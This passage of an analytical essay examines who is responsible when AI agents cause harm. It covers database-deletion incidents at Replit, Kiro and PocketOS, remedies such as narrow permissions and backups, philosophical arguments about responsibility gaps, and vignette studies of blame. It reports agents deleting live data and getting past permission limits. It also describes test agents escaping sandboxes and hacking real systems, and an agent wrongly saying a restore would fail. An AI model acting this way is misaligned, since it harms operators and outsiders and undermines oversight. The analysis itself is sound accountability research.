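Knight was liable under the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to establish, document and maintain controls reasonably designed to manage the risks of that access. The controls must block erroneous orders, and orders beyond preset financial limits, before they reach the market. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the company had "processes" to comply, which the SEC treated as a separate violation. Knight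 paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC described as its first case under the rule.

The firm was responsible for the controls because it had the access, so the SEC did not have to decide whether the technician, the programmers of 2005 or the software was to blame. This approach suits agents well because it does not depend on what an agent believed or which of several small lapses was the worst.

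The comparison is limited because the router followed fixed instructions and did not search for ways to reach a goal. The case shows that speed and weak controls can cause an enormous loss even without an optimiser. A hard limit on the $2 million account would have stopped the router for good, but an agent may look for a way round such a limit.

### Remedies and their costs

The table applies four common proposals to the recent cases. The judgements assume that each company had set the remedy up correctly.

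| Remedy | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and expiring permissions | Prevents the loss, given a separate live database | Prevents the outage | Prevents the loss if the token covers only domains or has expired |
| Confirmation from outside the agent | Probably prevents the loss | Probably prevents the outage | Prevents the loss if the request identifies the volume as live |
| Separate backups | Limit the loss of data | Little help | Limit the loss of data but not the disruption |
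| Agent identity and tracing | No help alone | No help alone | No help alone |

The server enforces permissions by comparing each request with a list attached to the credential. The list can name the operations allowed, the systems they apply to and the date the credential expires. A token that could only edit domains could not have deleted a volume, whoever found it. Expiry dates protect against forgotten credentials, whose permissions nobody will think to narrow.

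Narrowing an agent's permissions adds administration and interrupts work. Somebody has to decide what each task needs, and an agent with too few permissions will fail at jobs it should be able to do. A blocked agent may also search for another route, as in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, so narrowing its permissions achieves little if it can read a file containing a broader token. A company may also grant broader permissions than it realizes, as Amazon said it had with the engineer's role.

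Replit's main fix was a strict form of this remedy. It separated development databases from live ones, and Replit's *Production Databases* now states that the agent cannot modify live databases. But if the agent deletes a column or table during development, publishing the application makes the same change to the live database. The user has to notice the deletion before publishing, which is harder for someone who relies on the agent to understand the code.

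Keeping the development and production databases separate is also inconvenient. In a Replit forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user who understands the reasons for the separation still finds it "a little annoying" and asks how to go back. One reply suggests pointing the live application at the development database, which would restore the arrangement that led to Lemkin's data loss.

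A confirmation step holds a destructive command until someone approves it. Crane argues that an agent must not be able to complete this step itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the action by text message or email. An agent could easily type the name, so the separate channel matters most. The approver also needs to know what is at stake. An engineer who thought the agent was working in staging might well have approved a request to delete a volume if it didn't mention that the volume was live. At Replit, the check would have had to treat a command for updating a database as potentially destructive.

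People may click through confirmation requests if they see them often, and requiring confirmation also breaks scripts that run at night with nobody present. Railway built its interface partly for those scripts. The company chose delay instead, and now holds every volume deletion for 48 hours so that the customer can undo it. This requires little beyond extra storage, though it frustrates anyone who needs data to disappear immediately. The delay would have saved PocketOS's data, but the service could still have gone down that Saturday morning until somebody noticed. It also doesn't help when an agent erases records inside a volume without deleting the volume.

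Separate backups limit the damage however it is caused, provided that the credential that can destroy the original cannot also destroy the copy. With a daily copy elsewhere, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings, rather than the three months it faced losing that weekend. Backups require storage and tests that the copies can be restored, and they create a second place from which data can leak. Replit's customer had a working restore function but nearly gave up on it because the agent said it would fail. In the Kiro incident, the harm was an interruption of service, so backups would at best have sped up the rebuilding.

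Agent identity means giving each agent its own credential, tied to the person or company that runs it. Shavit and colleagues suggested that agents carry identifiers that outsiders could use to find out who is accountable. Anyone reading the log could then see that Kiro, not the engineer, had deleted the environment. Identification alone does not prevent harmful actions, but it allows a server to apply stricter rules to agents, such as a ban on deletions.

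Those rules work only while the agent uses its own credential. Railway has built a connection for agents that signs in through the customer's browser, uses short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, which may be true of what an agent can do through the connection. However, he also explains that the PocketOS agent skipped Railway's existing protections by going straight to an older part of the interface, and an agent with an ordinary token on disk could bypass the new connection in the same way. Identifiers also reduce operators' privacy, and some authority has to issue and check them.

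### Whether ordinary safety engineering is enough

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that developers and the companies deploying AI can manage accidents with methods already used in other industries. These include giving each system the least access it needs, monitoring it and building in mechanisms that fail safely. In their view, the power people give a system matters as much as its capability. They expect market incentives to drive many of these precautions, because a system that often destroys its owner's property is a bad investment, and want regulation where those incentives fall short.

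The three cases support them a good deal. Engineers had known a remedy for each loss for decades, and none of the remedies required a better understanding of language models. Replit began separating its databases over a weekend, and Railway changed its interface within days. Both customers recovered their data.

Critics reply that stronger agents will find gaps faster than operators can close them. Suppose that 1% of the routes around a company's controls are open, and that each route an agent tries has an independent chance of being one of them. The chance that it finds at least one opening is

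1 − (1 − share open)^(routes tried)

| Share of routes open | Routes tried | Chance of finding an opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 5% |
| 1% | 200 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18% |

In this example, the company closes nine-tenths of its gaps and is still less safe than it was with a less persistent agent. Real routes are not independent, and an agent may find an opening and not use it, as some models did in Anthropic's replays.

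Experience in 2026 partly supports the reply. After OpenAI rebuilt its software server and resumed testing on July 7, agents were escaping through it again within about a day. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists further cases from August, including a breach of an outside company by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and an escape by Moonshot's Kimi K3, which used an unintended internet connection to look up answers. According to the article, the agent in several of these cases had exploited an accidental opening without a malicious objective. The article also quotes Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who warns that an agent can follow one wrong decision with others that make things worse. Knight's staff did this without AI, but an agent could do it before a person had finished reading the first alert.

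Companies also tend to fix only the problem that has just caused them harm. Ten months before its larger loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It repaired that system and added a checklist item, but did not review its other controls against erroneous orders. The SEC criticised it for trying only to prevent "the exact problem at hand" from recurring. Railway's delay on deletions is a broader fix, but it still covers only one type of command.

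A control that has to anticipate how an agent will act, such as a ban on one command, becomes less reliable as agents get better at finding alternatives. A separate backup avoids this problem as long as no credential within the agent's reach can touch it. Ordinary engineering is therefore likely to remain effective when the thing at risk is a company's own data and the company can keep a copy. It is less likely to work for harms that no copy can undo, such as leaked medical records or an attack on a stranger. Companies also have less market incentive to prevent those harms, because much of the damage falls on people who did not choose the agent. Even at PocketOS, some of the harm fell on people who were left without their bookings and had never heard of Cursor or Railway.

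### What incident counts can measure

If agents caused such losses at a known rate, companies could weigh the cost of a remedy against the harm it prevents. The rate would be

harmful incidents / comparable tasks given to agents

Public records supply an incomplete top half and no bottom half.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists the PocketOS deletion on its *Cursor* page as incident 1469, based on three reports. The page also lists a customer support bot that invented a login policy, which led people to cancel subscriptions. Each counts as one incident, although the causes and losses had little in common. A total for a company or a year therefore counts the distinct events that people submitted and the editors accepted, regardless of severity.

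The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news about incidents, and its entries can repeat early mistakes. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin had restored the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent deleted "all backups", although Railway later used off-site copies. A count of permanent losses based on these entries would wrongly include both incidents.

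Publicity also determines which events get recorded. Lemkin and Crane both chose to post to their social media audiences. The Kiro outage became public only because employees spoke to a newspaper two months later. A company that restores a backup before its customers notice has little reason to tell anyone, so minor and well-handled accidents are probably the most under-reported. After a famous case, journalists look for similar ones, which can raise the number of recorded incidents even if agents behave no differently.

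The number of reported incidents can rise even as incidents per task become less frequent. If companies gave agents ten times as many tasks in a year and reported incidents grew fivefold, the reported rate per task would have halved. Developers and cloud providers hold the usage figures needed to check this, but those figures would have to separate agents that can alter live systems from agents that only suggest code.

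Company surveys capture some incidents that never make the news. But the share of companies reporting that an agent has ever caused an incident depends heavily on how much they use agents. If agents cause an incident in one of every 100,000 tasks, a company that runs 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of having an incident to report, while one that runs 200,000 has an 86% chance, even though their agents are equally safe. Respondents also differ in what they call an incident and can report only what they noticed, and some survey sponsors sell products meant to address the problem.

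Anthropic's review of its security tests came closer to a usable rate because the company had a complete set of logs to search, but it did not publish how many runs had an open connection. To calculate a similar rate for business systems, operators would need to log every destructive action an agent took, including the ones they reversed, and the number of tasks in which the agent had enough access to take one.

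## Philosophical arguments: can the system, its developer or its operator be blamed?

A company can find out why its agent deleted a database and still not know whether anyone deserves blame. Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame include control and the ability to foresee the harm, and philosophers usually add the capacity to respond to reasons. A driver who has an unexpected stroke lacks control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle can't foresee the harm. A two-year-old who lets the dog into the road may know that it will run, but can't yet weigh the reasons against opening the gate.

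People can still be to blame if their own earlier choices are the reason they don't meet a condition for blame. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, but he had it when he decided to drink before driving. Philosophers call this "tracing" responsibility back to an earlier choice. Much of the debate about AI is over how far responsibility can be traced this way.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

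Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harms for which nobody meets the conditions for blame. In his account, the operating manual for an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, and so transfers control of it from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

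Learning machines upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a vehicle on Mars records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, uses these records to choose its route, and falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and that the vehicle was acting on what it had learned on Mars. In another example, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money.

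The argument has three premises:

- It is fair to blame people only for what they could sufficiently control and predict.
- Nobody can sufficiently control or predict what a machine will do once it learns from its surroundings.
- The machine is not a proper target of blame either.

If all three are true, nobody is to blame for some of the harm these machines cause. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up the machines, so it would have to deal with this gap in responsibility.

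The argument depends on what people must be able to predict to be blamed. The elevator's manufacturer could not have known that it would strand this executive on this day, but could have known that a machine learning by trial and error would sometimes strand somebody, since Matthias himself describes errors as an unavoidable feature of such machines. He replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help assign responsibility. This is unconvincing because people often deserve blame for taking a risk even when they could not have predicted the particular harm. A company that stores fireworks next to a school is to blame for the fire even if it could not have known when it would happen. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without proper warnings, but calls this a different point, though it may be the main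 one for someone the machine has harmed.

The premise that nobody can predict a learning machine applies best to machines that keep learning during use. Most language models do not, so a developer can test the same model thousands of times before releasing it. An agent's behaviour is still hard to predict because it depends on what the agent encounters during a task. But a developer can often find out that a model tends to do something without knowing when it will do it next.

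### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asked who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

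Sparrow rejects blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and its choices reflect its own experience as well as their work. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer might accept the risk, as officers do with artillery shells that can land in the wrong place. But armies want these weapons because they choose targets intelligently, and Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Blaming the machine makes sense only if punishing it does, and punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move people to pity. He doubts that machines will ever suffer in that way. Since he also holds that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, he concludes that using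 such weapons would be wrong.

The weakest premise is that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. Someone who hires an assassin is responsible for the murder even though the assassin chose freely to commit it, and being hired doesn't reduce the assassin's own responsibility. Sparrow could answer that the person who hires an assassin intends the death, while the officer did not intend this one. But then the important difference is intention, not the weapon's autonomy. When a death is unintended, people usually ask whether somebody was careless, and Sparrow accepts that negligent programmers would be to blame.

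Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to answer for what they do. The comparison supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, since most people blame a commander more for sending children into battle precisely because the children can't bear the responsibility themselves. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* also rejects Sparrow's conclusion and argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility.

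### Many hands and convenient excuses

Eight years before Matthias, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had offered a different explanation of why nobody seems to answer for harm done by computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper of which she is a co-author, restate her argument and apply it to machine learning. She took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the view that people are to blame for harms they cause through faulty actions, and described four barriers that keep anyone from admitting to this:

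- **Many hands:** so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say whose fault led to the harm.
- **Bugs:** people treat errors in software as an unavoidable hazard.
- **The computer as scapegoat:** once people have blamed the machine, they look less closely at what its makers and users did.
- **Ownership without liability:** companies keep their rights over software while using its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for it.

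Nissenbaum's 1996 paper "Accountability in a Computerized Society" describes four barriers to holding people accountable for harm involving computers: many people contribute to the harm, bugs are accepted as inevitable, the computer gets blamed, and software owners avoid liability. The first three are easy to find in the incidents of 2025 and 2026. Four companies contributed to the loss of PocketOS's database, and the head of one of them blamed a "rogue customer AI". OpenAI described faults in its training exercises as hard to avoid. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the death but has no intentions. An agent that searches for credentials is much less like a bullet than the software of 1996 was, but the people who gave it access to those credentials still made their own choices.

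Cooper and colleagues add that views about which errors are unavoidable change over time. A bug once seen as bad luck counts as negligence when better tools can catch it. Machine learning can also make it more plausible to excuse an error as unavoidable, because a statistical system will make some mistakes however well it is built. Companies now build on models that other companies trained, so more people are involved, but the researchers regard tracing the resulting harms as a solvable technical problem.

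Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. This describes the known incidents better than a responsibility gap does, since in every one investigators found something that people should have done differently. But many small faults do not always add up to enough blame for a large harm. If everyone involved in the loss of the clinics' records was only slightly careless, the clinics might reasonably feel that nobody's share of the blame comes close to matching their loss.

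### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises his argument as a dilemma. If people can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target of blame, then it is a mistake to demand that somebody be blamed, and there is again no gap.

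Matthias could accept nearly all of this. He and Tigard agree that there may be harms for which no one is to blame, but disagree about whether anything is missing in such cases. The comparison with lightning is less apt when a company built the machine, deployed it and made money from it. The company is then an obvious target for the victim's anger, even if that anger turns out to be unjustified. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces this part of the dispute to an older one about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to such reactions.

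In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could not have predicted exactly what it would do. Nobody plausibly thinks that a machine's autonomy excuses carelessness or malice. A responsibility gap could therefore arise only when everyone took due care, and Königs complains that those who worry about gaps have not specified these cases.

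If a responsibility gap can arise only when people have taken due care, anyone who stops taking precautions is still to blame in the ordinary way. This answers the fear that people might become reckless if they expected to escape blame, punishment and claims for damages. Königs treats the duty to compensate as separate from blame, so a person might owe a victim money without having done wrong.

His answer works only if people know what due care is, and for AI agents they often don't. Before 2026, few evaluators would have thought it careless to leave a sentence out of a prompt. Due care also governs only how an organisation does something, so it doesn't limit how much the organisation does. A developer that takes every customary precaution has no reason, on this view, to run 10,000 risky tests instead of 100,000, although the larger number will harm more people. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023),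 in *The risks of autonomous machines*, come closer to addressing this problem. They also deny that there are responsibility gaps, and argue that we should instead ask whether the machines pose a morally acceptable level of risk.

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. He is writing about tragic choices, in which any decision leaves a serious moral claim unmet, such as choosing which of two patients gets the only ventilator. Whoever decides may feel guilty for years and be blamed by the family of the patient who went without. Leaving the decision to a machine could spare people that distress, but only if they don't then look for somebody to blame. He limits the argument to reliable systems and genuinely tragic choices, warns that companies might pretend a choice was tragic to escape blame, and suggests social insurance funds for victims of unexpected harm.

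The argument is reasonable within those limits, but it does not cover the kind of harm described so far. No serious moral claim required anyone to delete a car rental firm's bookings or put malicious code in a public registry. An agent that causes side effects like these has usually missed an option that would have harmed nobody.

### Blaming the system

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account of control Matthias used, held that people are responsible for an action only if it came from a process that responds to reasons. Roughly, a person acting from that process must fairly consistently recognise good reasons to act differently, and be able to act on at least some of them.

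In replays of the 2026 security tests, investigators came very close to returning the agents to the moment of a decision and changing one reason, which nobody can do with a person. The agents responded to some reasons, but much more reliably to firm orders than to their victims' interests. Mythos 5 could even acknowledge that its attack would harm someone and then continue. In a person, that would look like weakness of will, which people do blame. It is less clear what to call it in a system whose answers to questions may have little connection with how it chooses its actions.

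Some philosophers think a machine could be responsible without being much like a person. Christian List compares AI systems with corporations, which people hold responsible even though they feel nothing. According to Danaher, List finds it plausible to treat some AI systems as similar agents with a form of moral and legal responsibility, which would close the responsibility gap. Unlike a corporation, however, an agent working on a coding task has no property with which to pay its victims and no directors who can change how it works for fear of another lawsuit.

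Legal personhood could give an AI system property from which to pay compensation. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars objected that this could shield the people who profit from the machines. If the records company could register its agent as a separate legal person with no money, the clinics might win their case and collect nothing. A law could require the agent to carry insurance, but the company would then pay for the harm through its premiums, and it would be simpler to make the company pay directly.

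Punishing a model would accomplish very little. Sparrow considered docking a robot's wages, locking it up and destroying it, and concluded that none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered. Punishing one model also wouldn't clearly deter others. A threat of deletion in a prompt might change what an agent does, but so might any other sentence in the prompt.

Correction is more useful, and it does not require anyone to decide whether the model deserved it. Developers can retrain a model, restrict it or withdraw it, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. They still have to check that retraining made the model safer and did not just teach it to recognise a test. Because the developer chooses whether to take these measures, it remains an open question whether it should have taken them earlier.

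### What developers and operators can foresee

Sparrow compares programmers to the parents of grown children, which understates how much control developers have. Danaher mentions another comparison, with animal trainers. A trainer can't predict which visitor a dog will bite, but if she has been rewarding it for lunging at strangers, she can hardly claim that a bite was unforeseeable.

OpenAI did not intend to reward its agents for getting past the limits of an exercise, so how much blame it deserves depends on when it could have found out that it was doing so. By July, after the earlier escapes, it had little excuse for not knowing. Anthropic was reckless in choosing which version of Mythos 5 to release if it had evidence at the time that this version was more likely to overstep. If it had not looked for such evidence, its blame depends on whether it should have.

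Developers can pass on some responsibility by giving warnings. Sparrow accepts that when a manufacturer discloses a limitation, people who use the system anyway take on the risk. But a warning helps only if the operator can act on it. A notice that a model sometimes exceeds its authority would not have shown PocketOS which file contained a dangerous token. Cooper and colleagues add that the creator of a general-purpose model may keep some of the blame if the model's intended use was unclear.

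Operators have a different kind of control because they choose what an agent can reach, what it is told and who monitors it. They can make these choices well without being able to predict the agent's next action. Matthias objects that people cannot supervise a machine that works faster than they do. That is often true during a run, but the operator decided beforehand to use a machine that fast and how many copies to start. An organisation that launches tens of thousands of agents with nobody monitoring them can't later use the lack of monitoring to show that it had no control.

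### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the human operator closest to an accident, even when the whole system failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where the instruments had misled the operators.

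On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software repeatedly reclassified her, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

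The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of risk and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

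Vasquez met the usual conditions for blame, since she could brake and knew that her job was to watch the road. Elish's idea can still apply to her, because it requires only that the operator bears blame that belongs partly to others. Uber met the conditions too. It was well known long before 2018 that people who monitor a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention. A company that relies on one person's attention for hours, and removes a safeguard that might have worked when that attention lapsed, can foresee an eventual crash.

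Approval prompts can put an engineer in the same position. Suppose she approves 300 harmless commands from a coding agent in a week, and the next one deletes a live database. The log will correctly record that a human authorised the deletion, and her employer may call it user error even if the prompt did not identify the database as live. An essay published by AIhub adds that people in this position also prevent most failures by quietly correcting the system's mistakes, while the system gets the credit for being reliable. The volunteer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code did similar work without knowing about the test.

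### An agent told that its targets are fake

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to test how well a new model can hack. According to the prompt, everything the agent can reach is simulated. But the network is open, as it was in some of the tests in 2026, and the agent breaks into a real company's systems and copies its customer records.

If a human tester had received the same briefing, her ignorance would excuse her at first. She would be like an actor who fires a gun after the props master told him it contains blanks. Both rely on somebody whose job is to know, and have no evidence that anything is wrong. The tester's excuse weakens when she finds what look like real customers, because she could easily stop and ask. If she decides that the company is real and carries on, she has no excuse, whatever the briefing said.

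A tester who sees the evidence and explains it away is harder to judge. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W.K. Clifford described a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship, sends it to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford held him guilty even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Mythos 5 reasoned much like the shipowner when it treated signs of the real internet as signs of a clever imitation. A person who did that would be to blame for the belief as well as the harm. If a model can't be blamed, responsibility traces back to the people whose training left it with that habit and to whoever wrote the false sentence in the prompt.

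Those people may have been ignorant too. Perhaps the developer thought the evaluator had closed the connection, the evaluator thought the developer wanted it open, and neither lied. But a false belief excuses only those who took reasonable trouble to check it, and here either party could have tried to load a web page from inside the test. That would have taken little effort compared with the risk, since they were about to tell a capable agent to break into computers. Both are to blame, and neither is less to blame because the other could also have checked. They had told the agent to attack and left it free to reach outsiders, so an attack on some outsider was foreseeable, even though Matthias could point out that nobody was able to predict an attack on this particular company.

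Suppose both parties took care. They tested the seal that morning, told the agent not to touch outside systems and had someone watching, but the agent escaped within seconds through a software flaw nobody knew about. This is the sort of case Königs asked for. A European Commission report on self-driving cars, which Danaher summarises, divides the responsibility gap into five separate gaps, not all of which arise here.

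| Gap | What would be missing | In the careful version of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Anyone to explain the harm publicly | Closed, because the developer has the logs |
| Culpability | Anyone to blame | Open |
| Compensation | Anyone to pay | Open unless somebody pays without being at fault |
| Obligation | Anyone with a duty to prevent such harm | Closed, because both parties had that duty and must now fix the flaw |
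| Virtue | Anyone disposed to take responsibility | Depends on the people involved |

The developer's chief executive could declare that the company takes responsibility, as Replit's did after Lemkin lost his database. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether such a declaration could close a responsibility gap. The declaration could plausibly create a duty to explain and to pay, but it is hard to see how it could make a careful person guilty. The company whose records the agent copied might not mind, because it would have an explanation and its money, and the cost would fall on the developer, which chose to run the test for its own benefit. The excuse that nobody foresaw the escape would also work only once, because anyone who ran the same test the following week would know that an agent could get out.

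## Survey experiments: whom people blame

Matthias and Sparrow asked whether anyone deserves blame for what a machine does, while psychologists have studied whom people actually blame. Their findings matter because jurors, customers and voters react to accidents whether or not the philosophical question is settled. Psychologists mainly use vignette experiments, in which they write several versions of a short story about an accident, change one feature between them, and give each participant a version at random. Participants rate how much blame each party deserves, often from 0 to 100. In a vignette about the clinics' records, half the participants might read that the engineer had approved the delete command, and half that the agent never asked for approval. If the two groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the approval.

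Some researchers have participants rate each party's responsibility separately, while others have them divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties. The choice can change the result, because with a fixed total, blaming the machine more means blaming someone else less. Researchers often report the size of an effect as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

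### Cars with two drivers

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied cars in which a person and a machine share control: one drives while the other watches and can override. In every story about a mistake, the car kills a pedestrian. In some, the main driver is on a safe course and the backup swerves into the pedestrian, and in others, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup fails to intervene.

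In the first study, which had 786 American participants, when only one driver made a mistake, that driver scored about 64 points higher for blame and causing the death, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, the human scored about 17 points higher. A machine that was the main driver scored 68 if its backup was also a machine but 57 if its backup was a person, although it did the same thing in both cases. Low expectations of machines do not seem to explain this, because participants in an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), rated humans and machines as equally competent.

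In later studies, the gap was about 11 points out of 100 when 375 people read realistic newspaper articles about the crash, but only 2.6 points when 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population did the same task. That drop is too large to be due to chance, so it probably reflects who took part. Awad and colleagues predict that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when both drivers err, and suggest federal safety rules instead. The direction of the effect is well supported, since it appeared in 33 of 40 demographic groups, but a gap of 2.6 points is a weak basis for predicting verdicts.

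An engineer who approves an agent's bad command is in much the same position as a backup driver who fails to intervene. If the result carries over, the engineer would take some of the blame that the agent or its maker would otherwise get, as expected under the idea of the moral crumple zone.

### Whether a human-like AI draws blame away from people

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people who treat an AI as an autonomous agent may blame it instead of the humans behind it. Psychologists who study "mind perception" distinguish between seeing agency in a machine, such as the ability to plan, and seeing experience, such as the ability to feel pain.

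Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether perceiving a mind in an AI shifts blame. In one experiment, an AI that chose who got vaccinated first was described either as a plain program or as "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. Participants rated Tay's fault at 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.4 for the plain program. They did not blame the programmers and the company any less in Tay's case, and rated their fault slightly higher, though not by a statistically significant amount.

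In another experiment, 101 participants divided 100% of the responsibility for showing violent videos to a small child. When the AI had a name, a hobby and the ability to make intentional decisions, its share rose from 5.8% to 10.2% (*d* = 0.35), and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. The AI's share was still smaller than that of any of the human parties. Joo calls this shift in blame scapegoating but urges caution, because it appeared only when the shares had to total 100%. The evidence is also statistically weak, because both results only just passed a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and neither would have passed the stricter two-sided test.

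Wording alone seems to do less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans several pages of articles about AI. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think", while others read the same passage with "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms. The human-like wording had little or no effect on these rankings or on other opinions about AI. Articles about catastrophic risks did change opinions, so the method could detect a shift.

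Hou and colleagues varied the description of AI in general, whereas Joo varied the description of the culprit. That difference may not explain their different results, because *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* also varied the description of the culprit, an AI that gave costly medical advice, and found no significant effect. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI mattered more. The results may differ because a biography that mentions a dog makes an AI seem more human than human-like verbs do.

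Research on brands adds another conflicting finding. According to a press release reproduced in Therapy Toronto's *Study suggests consumers are less forgiving of brand failures*, customers punish a brand less when an algorithm makes a mistake than when a person does, but this leniency shrinks if the algorithm resembles a person, as Alexa does. A company that gives its agent a name and a personality might therefore get less sympathy. Joo's participants had to blame someone else less if they blamed the AI more, whereas a customer can blame both the AI and the company.

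### Agents that choose their own methods

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest to cases of harm by language-model agents. Its stories involve hacking bank accounts to make money. The researchers varied who set the goal, who chose hacking as the method and who carried it out, and participants in the UK and the US rated blame from 0 to 100.

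| Goal set by | Method chosen by | Hacking done by | Blame on the person | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Person | AI | AI | 50 | 74 |
| AI | AI | AI | 49 | 73 |
| AI | AI | Person | 87 | 57 |
| AI | Person | Person | 94 | 26 |

The second row is the side-effect case, in which a user makes a harmless request and the AI finds a harmful way to fulfil it. Participants still gave the user a rating of 50, though they rated the AI higher. They gave a human hacker who chose the method 94 and an AI that did the same 74, so they held a person to a higher standard for the same act.

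Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the story. When the user had asked only for money, participants judged that a developer that had skipped its safety tests caused the loss about as much as the AI did. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. Participants evidently did not think the AI's independence excused its developer. They also judged a developer that ignored alarming test results about the same as one that never ran the tests. However, the user had ordered the hacking in only one of those two stories, so the comparison does not establish that people see the two failures as equally bad.

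*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to report the opposite. Participants read about a bank employee who assesses loans with a partner, either a colleague or an AI. The team makes a harmful mistake, such as rejecting applicants unfairly, and nothing in the story indicates which partner caused it. Across four studies with about 1,800 people, participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI (*d* = 0.24 to 0.71). They did so even when they imagined being the employee, although people usually prefer to blame someone else.

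The two sets of results are consistent if people hold responsible whoever had a real choice. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI chose to hack. Nyilasy and colleagues left the choice open, and their participants assumed that the AI had less freedom than the employee. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for the shift in responsibility, but perceiving a mind in the AI did not. The severity of the harm mattered little, with an 11-point gap for a filing error and a 14-point gap for irresponsible lending.

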